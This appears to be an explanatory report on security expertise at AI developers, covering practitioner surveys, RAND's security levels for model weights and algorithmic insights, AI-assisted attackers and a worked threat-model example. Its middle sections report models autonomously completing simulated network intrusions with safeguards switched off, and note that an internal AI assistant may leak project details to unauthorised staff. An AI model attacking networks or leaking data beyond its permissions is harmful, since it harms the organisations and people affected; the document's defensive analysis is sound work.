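# Security expertise in AI companies and the gap with what their models can do

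## What security work is, and why AI research skill does not supply it

Computer security is the work of keeping systems and data under their owner's control while other people try to take that control away. AI developers, the companies that train and deploy large AI models, need it for the same reasons a bank does. They also need it because their most expensive product, a trained model, is a set of files. These files hold the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies them has the model.

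Most of what an AI developer runs would be familiar to any software company. Customers use a website to sign in, pay and reread old conversations. Engineers keep source code in repositories, and automated tools with broad permissions build and publish software from it. Training runs on clusters of thousands of machines that share networks, storage and a scheduler. Model servers hold copies of the weights and answer many customers at once. Customers also connect assistants to their mail, files and company databases, so an outsider who takes over an assistant may get the mail as well. A thief with a password to the right storage can steal a model without understanding how it works.

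### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the system's owner did not permit. For example, a billing page might show a customer her invoice at an address ending in 1041, but show her a stranger's invoice if she types 1042 instead. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw, such as a ten-line script that counts upward through the invoice numbers and saves every page.

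Flaws in widely used products get a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can refer to them the same way. They also get a severity score out of 10, based on how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much harm would follow. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of CVE-2020-0674, a flaw in Internet Explorer with a base score of 7.5 that let attackers run their own code remotely. The invoice flaw would usually get no number, because the company repairs its own website and customers have nothing to install. A developer's CVE count therefore leaves out many flaws.

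A threat model is a written statement of what an organisation protects, from which attackers, and to what standard. For example, it might state that a criminal who has one employee's password must never be able to open customer files with that password alone. RAND's five security levels are a ready-made scale for the standard. Least privilege means giving each person, program or agent only the access its task needs, so a tool that publishes documentation can write only to the documentation folder. Defence in depth means layering protections so that no single failure exposes what they protect. For example, a thief with a stolen password also needs the employee's phone, and if he gets that too, a login from an unfamiliar country triggers an alert.

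### Web, systems and deployment security

Security people specialise, and an AI developer needs at least three specialisms.

Web security deals with whatever a browser or an app can reach. A practitioner might spend Monday reviewing the design of a new button for sharing conversations, asking who can open the link and for how long. On Wednesday she might test whether the server checks permissions on every request or the app only hides the button from people who shouldn't use it. She might spend the rest of the week assessing reports from outside researchers, many of which are wrong, and changing shared code so that the mistake she just fixed can't recur on other pages.

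Systems security covers the lower layers of computing: operating systems, networks, hardware and the isolation between programs that share a machine. When someone publishes a flaw in the Linux kernel, practitioners have to work out whether it affects the training cluster and, if so, persuade the people running a month-long training job to accept a restart. They also check that a program inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what the program can access, cannot reach the storage that holds the model weights.

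Deployment security covers the path from an engineer's laptop to a running service, including build tools, third-party packages, cloud permissions, and the secret keys that programs use to identify themselves to each other. A typical problem is a key that someone pasted into a notebook and uploaded. Replacing the key takes minutes, but searching the logs for strangers who used it before then can take days. Between such incidents, practitioners remove permissions that nobody has used for months and check that the packages the build downloads each night still come from the people who wrote them.

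These skills overlap, but someone who is very good at breaking sign-in pages may never have configured a cluster network.

### How machine-learning research differs

A good machine-learning researcher could learn any of this. The research itself, though, trains other habits.

Researchers usually score a model by its average performance over a test set, where going from 98% to 99% is a good result because it halves the errors. But attackers don't draw their inputs from the test set. If a filter stops 99% of hostile inputs and someone sends 300 independent variants, the chance that the filter stops all of them is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal. A missing permission check fails every time, so if one page in a hundred lacks the check, an attacker will use that page.

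According to *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021), academics typically try to beat a particular benchmark on fixed training data. An adversary, by contrast, changes tactics once a defence works. Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST says in Goldman's *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* (2026) that no finite set of guardrails holds against every hostile prompt, so the work of defending AI products never ends. In the same article Gary McGraw, a co-founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, points to a confusion between an AI system's skill at security tasks and its own security, which AI developers are especially prone to. Today's benchmarks mostly measure the skill, and a high score is no evidence that the systems themselves, or the sign-in pages in front of them, are secure.

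The code for an experiment may be used for only a week, and for that week it's sensible to write the password into the script and run everything as administrator. This becomes a security problem when the experiment turns into a product and nobody removes these shortcuts. One respondent to the survey by Boenisch and colleagues had never thought about securing their systems, mainly because these were "research oriented rather than production oriented".

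In adversarial machine learning, a branch of AI research, researchers do study worst cases. They look at attacks on models themselves, such as poisoning (tampering with training data) and evasion (altering an input so that the model gets it wrong). This is a real security discipline, but it doesn't prepare them to run a sign-in system.

The same mismatch has occurred outside AI. Microsoft had many excellent programmers in July 2001, when the CodeRed worm exploited a single-line error to spread through its web server software. In January 2002 the company stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to clear the known bugs. This effort led to the Security Development Lifecycle, a routine that has since become standard in the industry. Siva Kumar and colleagues, all at Microsoft, say that reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and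 Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of its database server. Counts of reported flaws depend on how hard people look, so the exact figures warrant some caution. But skill at building software had not given Microsoft the skill to secure it, and the company needed a deliberate and expensive effort to add that skill.

### What practitioners knew, 2020 to 2022

For their 2020 paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure at each of 28 organisations. At some of the smaller ones, the same person did both jobs. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 out of 28, which doesn't match its results. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial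 machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it.

The more telling finding is that respondents often assumed someone else had dealt with the problem. Many security analysts thought that popular machine-learning toolkits had already been through rigorous security testing, because large companies had released them. Organisations that rented their models expected the provider to have handled security. The sample had no startups and leaned towards banks, hospitals, governments and security firms, which are probably more careful than average.

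Boenisch and colleagues ran an online survey from July to October 2020. Of 1,471 people who clicked the link, 94 finished, and removing students left 83 practitioners. The questionnaire explained four attacks on models, and 24% of the practitioners had never heard of any of them. Only 30% had learned anything about machine-learning security or privacy at university. Although 65% rated securing models as important or very important, that opinion had practically no correlation with what they knew (r = 0.07). Knowledge did not depend on level of degree, but it did correlate with years of working with machine learning (r = 0.36), which suggests that people who learn about this subject do so on the job. The respondents were unpaid volunteers for a survey about security, so awareness among practitioners in general was probably lower.

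*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), the largest of these studies and the most useful here, reports a survey of 139 practitioners that covered security in general as well as attacks on models. Of the respondents, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% reported knowledge of security, and 17.3% reported knowledge of both and of adversarial machine learning. When asked for their most pressing security challenge in AI, they mentioned ordinary security matters, such as access control and software supply chains, 35 times and attacks on models 21 times. Five people described an actual attack on a model, though some of those cases may have been accidents. One respondent thought that "traditional cybersecurity attacks are generally applicable in AI" and are still the most common kind.

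That last result complicates how people usually cite this literature. Most of the questions tested knowledge of attacks such as poisoning and evasion, so a low score shows unfamiliarity with a young research field. It doesn't show that the same person would get a permission check wrong. Only the 34.5% figure directly concerns ordinary security, and it is self-reported, which makes it weak evidence. In a smaller interview study, *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), a similar proportion had a security background, at 6 of the 14 practitioners who filled in the questionnaire.

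### Has the picture changed?

Employers increasingly want security staff with AI skills. The AI Workforce Consortium, an industry group, found that 28.5% of cybersecurity job postings in the G7 countries asked for them, up from 14.2% a year earlier, according to SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026). Existing security teams often lack these skills. In ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), a survey of 16,029 security professionals, AI was the most pressing skills need (41%), followed by cloud security (36%), and 28% named application security, which is roughly the web specialism. So traditional security skills are scarce too, and an AI developer that wants to hire people with them competes with other employers. In the same survey, 24% of respondents listed misconfigured systems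 as a consequence of missing skills.

SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) covers 947 respondents, mostly security leaders. It found that 54% of organisations had AI governance policies on paper, and 38% gave staff comprehensive AI security training. SANS sells training and ISC2 sells certification, so neither is neutral about whether more of it is needed, but other evidence is consistent with their findings. ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security, found that 71% of organisations had not run a response exercise for an AI incident, according to Mascellino's *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (2026). *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on interviews with staff of security operations centres. The researchers planned a stage for introducing risks specific to language models because they assumed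 that security experts might not have them in mind.

There is much less recent evidence about AI engineers. Nobody seems to have surveyed them about security on the scale of Grosse and colleagues since that study. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still calls practitioners' awareness low, but it relies on earlier studies, including that of Boenisch and colleagues, rather than new data. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) collected new data for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* and found that a background in security was associated with concern about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning was not. However, they surveyed only twelve people, some of whom they recruited at a 2023 conference. The survey included two questions about each kind of background, and for one pair of these questions the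 p-values were 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning, which fall on either side of the customary 0.05 threshold but differ too little to be relied on.

In interviews for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a developer who uses AI coding assistants said they knew about SQL injection but "wouldn't know how to test for it". SQL injection is a decades-old web attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes builders of AI agents who leave security to the model, through a vaguely worded prompt, or to end users who can't fully assess the risks. Siva Kumar and colleagues found the same habit of leaving security to someone else in 2020. It has evidently persisted, and some builders now leave security to the model itself.

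### The skills gap and the speed gap

People who say that AI companies have a security gap may mean a skills gap or a speed gap. The skills gap is the difference between an organisation's ability in AI research and its ability in security, and everything above concerns this gap. The speed gap is the difference between how fast AI-assisted attackers find and use flaws and how fast defenders find and fix them.

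The speed gap is newer. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a US House subcommittee, traces how quickly the search for software flaws has been automated. In the summer of 2024, an AI agent found and patched a single vulnerability in a common database program. In late spring 2025, Berkeley researchers used the leading models at the time to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and later that summer Google announced about 20 found by its own agent. By 2026, models were finding serious flaws in large numbers. Rob van der Veer, who founded the AI Exchange at the security community OWASP, told Goldman that weaknesses in AI systems are now often discovered before their developers know of them, which favours attackers.

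The two gaps need different remedies. A developer with good security engineers can still take three weeks to ship a fix because it has to wait for a training run to end. Another developer may have AI tools that find flaws quickly but nobody who can judge which results matter.

There is a serious case that the skills gap has largely closed at the top of the industry. Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that the novelty of frontier AI "does not demand novel security practices". He listed familiar controls: layered defences, access controls, internal reviews, authorised attacks and continuous monitoring. The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and several of them ran large security teams long before they trained a language model. On this view, the big developers employ strong security staff, and their failures look like those of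 any software company that has grown too fast. McGraw compares the situation to the 1990s, when banks discovered that they had become software companies and learned to cope.

Much of this is persuasive, though Meserole speaks for an organisation that the developers fund, and he concedes in his testimony that models and the software around them fail in unpredictable ways that traditional security never planned for. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), by researchers at RAND and the security company Irregular, gives a preliminary list of 60 possible projects, which suggests that established practices do not cover everything. The argument also fits Microsoft and Google, which brought decades of security practice to AI, better than OpenAI and Anthropic, which began as research organisations and had to build theirs while growing very quickly. None of the surveys reports separate results for frontier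 developers, the companies with the most capable models, so the disagreement has to be judged on the record of what has gone wrong in their products and systems.

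## Deciding what to protect and from whom

That record is hard to judge without knowing what each developer had set out to protect, and from whom. A company has failed badly if a teenager copies its unreleased model in a weekend, but it may still have met its own standard if the thief was a foreign intelligence service that spent two years and $50 million. A threat model is a written record of that standard, made before anything goes wrong.

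### The four steps of a threat model

A security team writes a threat model by listing the company's assets, ranking potential attackers, setting a target security level for each asset and choosing the controls needed to reach that level.

An AI developer's list of assets should cover at least model weights, algorithmic insights (techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to build), user data, source code, and the research environments where staff run experiments. Each entry should record where the copies are, who can reach them, and what would happen if someone stole, altered or destroyed them. Model weights need more than one entry. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, points out that developers keep many models they never release. Some have no safeguards because testers need them that way, some are trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour,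 and some have extra training in cybersecurity. A thief could do more harm with some of these than with the public product, and a small internal variant may never go through the evaluation that would reveal this.

Attackers differ in what they want as well as in what they can do. An extortion gang will take user data because it can threaten to publish it, but it has little use for a training technique, which a rival developer could use for years. The team therefore ranks attackers separately for each asset and counts the company's own employees among them.

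Choosing the target security level is the uncomfortable step, because it means naming the attackers the company will not try to stop. Protecting against a major state's best operation is very expensive and slows research, and few assets justify it. Someone senior should sign the decision, since an engineer can't accept that risk on the company's behalf.

The team chooses controls last, after it has settled on the asset and the class of attacker. For each route that such an attacker could take to the asset, the team picks a measure that blocks the route or at least raises an alarm. A company that starts from a list of controls will probably end up with good protection only on the routes it happened to think of.

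### RAND's five attackers and five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) works through the last three of these steps for a single asset, a model's weights. RAND chose weights because a thief would get the results of expensive training for little money. Training GPT-4 reportedly took $78 million of computing, while running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. For the report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and six national security officials.

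An earlier RAND report defined five classes of attacker by how much effort goes into a single operation. Its follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), keeps the same definitions.

| Class | Effort behind one operation | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited skills, for days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional, for weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
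| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, for months, or one insider | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
| 4 | 100 specialists, for a year, with state support | $10 million | Leading state hacking groups |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with methods years ahead of public knowledge, for years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

RAND puts insiders in class 3, even though they may have no hacking skill, because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a syndicate.

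Next, the researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. They included a vector if someone had used it in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. The vectors range from unpatched software, stolen passwords and forgotten copies of the weights to bribery, wiretaps and a military takeover. Some attacks are cheap, such as one using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Twelve of the 38 vectors depend on physical access to equipment or on influencing people.

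Experts then scored every vector for every class from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility), assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic protection. These scores largely determine the five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Defences against a vector start at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that vector. For example, if a vector scores 1 for the first three classes and 3 for class 4, the defences against it start at SL4. Eight vectors follow this pattern, and a company that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against any of them.

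The levels are cumulative. A company reaches SL1 largely by using modern cloud services and turning on their protections: multifactor login, single sign-on (one login for several services), least privilege, access logs and reasonably prompt updates. RAND advises companies at this level against building their own security products, which are more likely to introduce vulnerabilities than fix them.

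SL2 means applying basic security practices throughout the company. The company moves the weights from laptops to servers, staff log in with hardware keys, and the security team tracks every copy. Outsiders review the defences, a bug bounty pays people who report flaws, and someone qualified is always on call. But SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks to a system at this level.

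SL3 covers insiders. Authorised staff can work with the weights only through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. A well-funded outside red team gets the designs and code, and also simulates an insider attack. The company needs two independent layers of security because it must assume that the attacker already has some unexpected access.

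At SL4, RAND no longer relies on ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the critical points. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store, and confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs, even from the machine processing them. The company also vets its investors and builds four independent layers of defense. SL5 adds a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, and the same protection as top-secret intelligence, with eight layers in all. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach, and it cautiously defines the level as a system that one could "plausibly" claim would stop most top-priority state operations.

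The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed on details of SL3. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking that the SL3 measures would stop anybody to thinking that no system would seriously hinder a class 5 attacker. Some held that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. States rarely reveal their operations, so there is little evidence to settle these disputes, and the upper levels are best read as informed guesses. The report covers only theft of weights, so its levels don't give a developer a plan for protecting user data and source code or for preventing tampering.

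### Why insights are harder to contain than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the method to algorithmic insights, which are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief with the computing power and engineers to use a stolen insight can improve every model they train afterwards, whereas stolen weights give them only one model.

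Weights are large files that a company can keep in a few guarded places. Insights are scattered across code, design documents, chat messages, slides and researchers' memories, and many people need them to do their jobs. They can also be short. Workshop participants thought the idea behind the transformer, the design used in today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. A limit on outgoing data that would hold back a terabyte of weights would not stop someone from sending a paragraph describing such an idea.

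For this reason Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 vectors, six of them specific to insights. These six include former employees, people reading over a researcher's shoulder, and elicitation (drawing someone out in conversation). An internal AI assistant with access to the whole codebase may also leak details of a project to a researcher who has no permission to see them. The evidence comes mainly from 20 experts, who gave yes-or-no ratings of feasibility that the researchers converted to a five-point scale, so small differences between scores mean little. But the experts consistently ranked human sources first, and they judged that even class 1 attackers could use exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former staff.

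The main defence is compartmentalisation, where each person knows only the part they need. This is ordinary good practice at the lower levels, but at the upper levels it can mean restricting researchers' travel and whom they talk to, which is a serious drawback in a field that advances through discussion. A company may reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. The two targets aren't fully independent, though, because someone who steals the weights can infer some of the techniques behind them.

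### What has to start years ahead

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a draft standard by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore contains only requirements with long lead times, mainly buildings, hardware and staff. For example, a company can't quickly add electromagnetic shielding to a finished data centre, whereas it can tighten its password rules in a week. The standard arranges its requirements in ten families taken from NIST's standard catalogue of security controls, so a company that already uses the catalogue can see what is new.

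Under the draft, a developer's research network has no connection to the outside world. The network contains weight enclaves, each within a single building, that run only code that has passed testing and been digitally signed. Researchers can't experiment interactively in the enclaves, so they and their AI systems do that elsewhere on the isolated network. A physical limit on bandwidth slows anything leaving an enclave, and larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. This rule might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, though one speculative workaround is to carry updates between sites by drive once a day.

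Hardware takes the longest to change because chips take years to design. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them, and they note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host processor for part of this protection. A developer that wants such a feature has to ask for it before the manufacturer settles the design.

The draft expresses doubt that a private company can vet staff well enough to keep out a major intelligence service without government help. It also requires developers to screen incoming data for hidden attacks on models, while acknowledging that nobody can yet do this reliably against a skilled opponent. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, which shows that the developers know what SL5 would involve but doesn't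 commit either company to building it.

### Where developers stand

No frontier developer has published an independent audit against RAND's levels. The most quoted estimate comes from a conference talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025). Thiergart thought most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, a few might have begun on SL4, and some were much lower. She called this her own estimation and said that nobody states it publicly. Her opinion is informed by close work with the companies' security staff, but she also leads an effort to persuade them to do more, and the estimate dates from May 2025.

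A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the companies at roughly SL3, again without an assessment to support the figure. Its best evidence is Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which describes one SL4 measure (machines that run only approved programs) and a limit on outgoing data. The network enforces that limit, whereas SL4 requires hardware to enforce it. The essay also says that in April 2026 unauthorised people reached an unreleased Anthropic model through a contractor's access.

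A single security level can mislead. RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. A company with most SL3 measures and a few from SL4 may still leave open a route that a class 2 attacker can use, which puts it at SL1 against that attacker.

The developers' promises are easier to check. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo examined two of their safety frameworks as they stood in 2025. For models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, Google DeepMind planned to reach SL2, which is not designed to stop crime syndicates or insiders. OpenAI's framework did not commit it to any concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, so he judged the companies by a standard he helped create, but SL2 excludes insiders by definition.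 Even if the companies have since reached SL3, they still cannot resist attacks by states.

Nevo gives two reasons why competition won't lead AI companies to invest enough in security. A company bears only part of the harm when someone steals or sabotages its model, and one that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't.

### How AI changes the ranking of attackers

RAND's classes rest on the assumption that skilled labour is scarce, and AI models now supply some of that labour. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The network had no active defenders, and the model succeeded in three of ten attempts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran that test and then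 built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run. Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

Models' cyber capabilities have also grown faster than forecast. AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first estimate implies growth of about 2.8 times a year, and the second nearly six times. Models released since then have exceeded both rates. As a result, evaluators are running out of tests hard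 enough to measure what the newest models can do, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

Criminals can't easily switch off the safeguards on a commercial model, but they can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Through most of 2025, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to ten months in cyber ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the gap at four to seven months as of July 2026. On three new test networks, the Kimi model, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, matched what Anthropic's Mythos 5 could do in June. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November. A security team should therefore expect attackers to have today's best capabilities, without restrictions, by about the middle of 2027.

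The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and found that it still had limits. It succeeded in all of the network attack and exploitation tasks, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in only 52% of the tasks that involve evading detection, about the same as Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports no success against fully hardened targets. However, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world systems without human help.

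#### Does AI lift attackers by a whole class?

*Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that the newest models may rival some of the best-resourced attackers. A more modest claim is that AI raises low-skilled attackers by one class, so a hobbyist can now do what used to take a professional.

One documented case is weaker support for the modest claim than it first appears. In April 2026 the technology chief of Hacktron, a security company, used Anthropic's Claude Opus to build a working exploit for the outdated browser engine inside the chat app Discord. VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* reports that this took about $2,283 and a week of work, including roughly 20 hours of hands-on guidance. That sum exceeds RAND's limit for class 1 and is well within the limit for class 2. But the technology chief was an expert who had to keep correcting the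 model, so the case shows a professional working faster and is little evidence of what hobbyists could do. Several models have since surpassed the one used.

Under RAND's definitions, class 2 attackers differ from class 1 mostly in skill and working time. A model can provide both, and the Zero Energy result suggests that models now do. A model can provide only part of what separates class 3 from class 2, because a syndicate also has established infrastructure and an insider has access. Class 4 attackers have the legal protection of a state, can intercept communications and can send people to bribe an employee or enter a building, none of which a model can provide. So the claim probably holds for attacks over a network by the lowest classes, and becomes weaker with each higher class.

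Reports from the field are more modest still. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave attackers "no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This seems to mean that these attackers did familiar things faster and more cheaply. A typical attacker in the NCSC's caseload is presumably a competent criminal already, so the report doesn't show what AI does for a beginner.

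Cheaper attacks matter even if no attacker moves up a class, because attackers can make more attempts. RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a year is 18% with ten attempts and 87% with a hundred. A security team should now assume that anyone who attacks its internet-facing systems has class 2 skills, and should set a target of at least SL2 for those systems.

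#### The speed gap

AI has also shortened the time defenders have to respond. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. The essay gives no method for either figure, so only the direction of this 700-fold drop is safe to rely on.

There is no equally simple figure for how long defenders take to install a fix, but individual cases suggest it often takes far too long. Discord's browser engine was nine major versions behind, or more than eight months at Chrome's usual pace of about one new version every four weeks. RAND cites the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

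A system is exposed for roughly the time it takes to patch minus the time it takes attackers to produce an exploit. A company that takes eight months to patch would, on average, finish before attackers who need 9.7 months, but it would be exposed for nearly the whole eight months if they need only ten hours. Even faster attackers could add at most ten hours to that exposure, while patching within a day would remove almost all of it.

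Defenders have the same models as attackers, and some use them well. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Frontier developers can also use a new model to look for flaws in their own code months before attackers get anything comparable.

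I think this reply is right about finding flaws but too optimistic about everything that follows. A published fix protects nobody until the people who run the software install it. Nevo argues that defenders adopt AI more slowly because, unlike attackers, they need evaluations, approvals and coordination between teams before they can change an important system. The NCSC's Dave Chismon made a similar argument in September. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised exposing less to the internet and patching within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

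### Can a company pass every check and still lose its model?

One objection to formal levels is that they measure compliance rather than resistance to attack. RAND defines each level by the attackers it stops, but a company can complete the list of measures for a level and still not stop those attackers. For example, SL3 requires two independent security layers, but if administrators reach both through the same single sign-on system, one stolen session defeats both. RAND also matched its measures to the attackers of 2024, and those measures give less protection now that a lone attacker can use an AI model.

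RAND anticipated much of this. It says its benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and it warns that an overly prescriptive framework can distract an organisation from its particular needs. It kept the levels because companies that set their own requirements end up with very different ideas of what "secure" means, which is a problem when the public shares the consequences. The sensible compromise is to aim to meet the definition of a level, use the list as a starting point, and pay skilled people to try to break in.

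### A worked example

Suppose a developer with 250 employees sells a model that reads shipping documents. The weights take up 600 gigabytes, and the security team wants a threat model for them.

The team first searches for copies and finds nine. Two are on researchers' workstations and one is in storage that a former contractor can still open. 85 accounts can read at least one copy. The team deletes six copies and keeps those on the training cluster, the model servers and the backup system.

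Next it considers who would want the file. An extortion gang would, and so would an employee leaving for a competitor. A state probably wouldn't, because free open-weight models are nearly as good at most tasks and the company's advantage lies in a narrow trade. The serious attackers are therefore in class 3.

The team sets the target at SL3 and writes it as a testable claim: "We can stop ten professionals working for several months, or any single employee, from removing the weights." The chief executive signs this claim and a statement accepting that a leading state hacking group might succeed.

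To stop an employee from copying the weight file, the team cuts the number of accounts that can read it from 85 to 8. Other researchers run and fine-tune the model through an interface that doesn't let them download the file, and any export needs two approvals. Some rightly complain that debugging now takes longer. To stop a gang with a stolen laptop, the team requires hardware keys and blocks direct connections from laptops to the weight store.

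A gang that has taken over a model server could still send the weights out slowly, disguised as answers to customers. Customers receive about 500 million tokens a day, or roughly 2 gigabytes of text. The team caps outgoing traffic at 3 gigabytes a day, so a thief who used the entire allowance would need 200 days to send out the weights, and one who left room for the customers' answers would need 600. RAND calls for hardware-enforced limits only at SL4, and this company can only afford to enforce its cap in software. It therefore sends the alarm to a separate system that the model servers can't reach.

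Finally, the team hires a red team, gives it an ordinary researcher's account and puts a 600-gigabyte dummy file next to the weights. The red team gets the file out in nine days through the backup system, which also copies everything to a second cloud provider every night. The team had listed the backup system but not this second copy. On paper, the company had every control it had planned. It moves the backups behind the same interface, corrects the list of copies and schedules another test for the spring.

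## Staffing and organising the security team

In that example, nobody was responsible for knowing where the backups went. The engineers who ran the backup system knew about the second cloud provider, and the security team knew which files mattered, but no one person knew both. Organising a security team largely means preventing such gaps by giving every control an owner who understands it and has the authority to act when it fails.

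### Eight jobs and what they produce

An AI developer needs people for eight kinds of security work. In a small company, one person may do several of them, but each kind of work should still produce something that a board member or auditor can ask to see.

| Job | What it should produce |
|---|---|
| Product security | Reviews of new features, fixes for flaws in the website and apps, shared code that checks permissions |
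| Infrastructure security | Hardened settings for clusters and model servers, a dated record of patches |
| Identity | A current list of the people and programs that can open each asset, prompt removal of access when someone leaves |
| Detection and response | Alerts, someone to answer them, a written account of each incident |
| Insider risk | Checks on staff with sensitive access, reviews of unusual downloads |
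| Physical security | Controlled entry to offices and machine rooms, visitor records |
| Offensive testing | Reports of successful break-ins, with enough detail for engineers to repeat them |
| Compliance | Evidence for customers, auditors and regulators that the controls exist and are running |

Product security is roughly the web specialism described earlier, and infrastructure security covers systems and much of deployment. Identity needs its own staff because programs and AI agents have accounts, just as people do. Someone usually tells the IT department when an employee leaves, but an experiment's accounts stay open after it ends until somebody looks for them.

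Some security jobs are unwise to combine. An administrator of the login system can give himself access to a file and then delete the record of having done so, so somebody else has to review what he does. A tester who also designed the defences will tend to try the attacks she already planned for.

Databricks' conference speaker profile *Jason Clinton* indicates how Anthropic groups these jobs. Clinton was the company's first chief information security officer (CISO), the executive in charge of security, and is now deputy CISO. He oversees detection and response, compliance, physical security, security engineering and IT. Including IT makes sense because IT staff manage laptops and employee accounts, which are among the most common ways for attackers to get into a company, and at other companies these staff often report to an executive with other priorities.

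### Where security meets safety

Frontier developers also employ large groups whose titles sound like security but who do different work and would not normally notice a stolen administrator password. A safeguards team tries to stop customers from misusing the product, for example to write malware. Evaluation staff measure what a new model can do, including how well it can hack. Alignment researchers try to train models that act as their developers intend.

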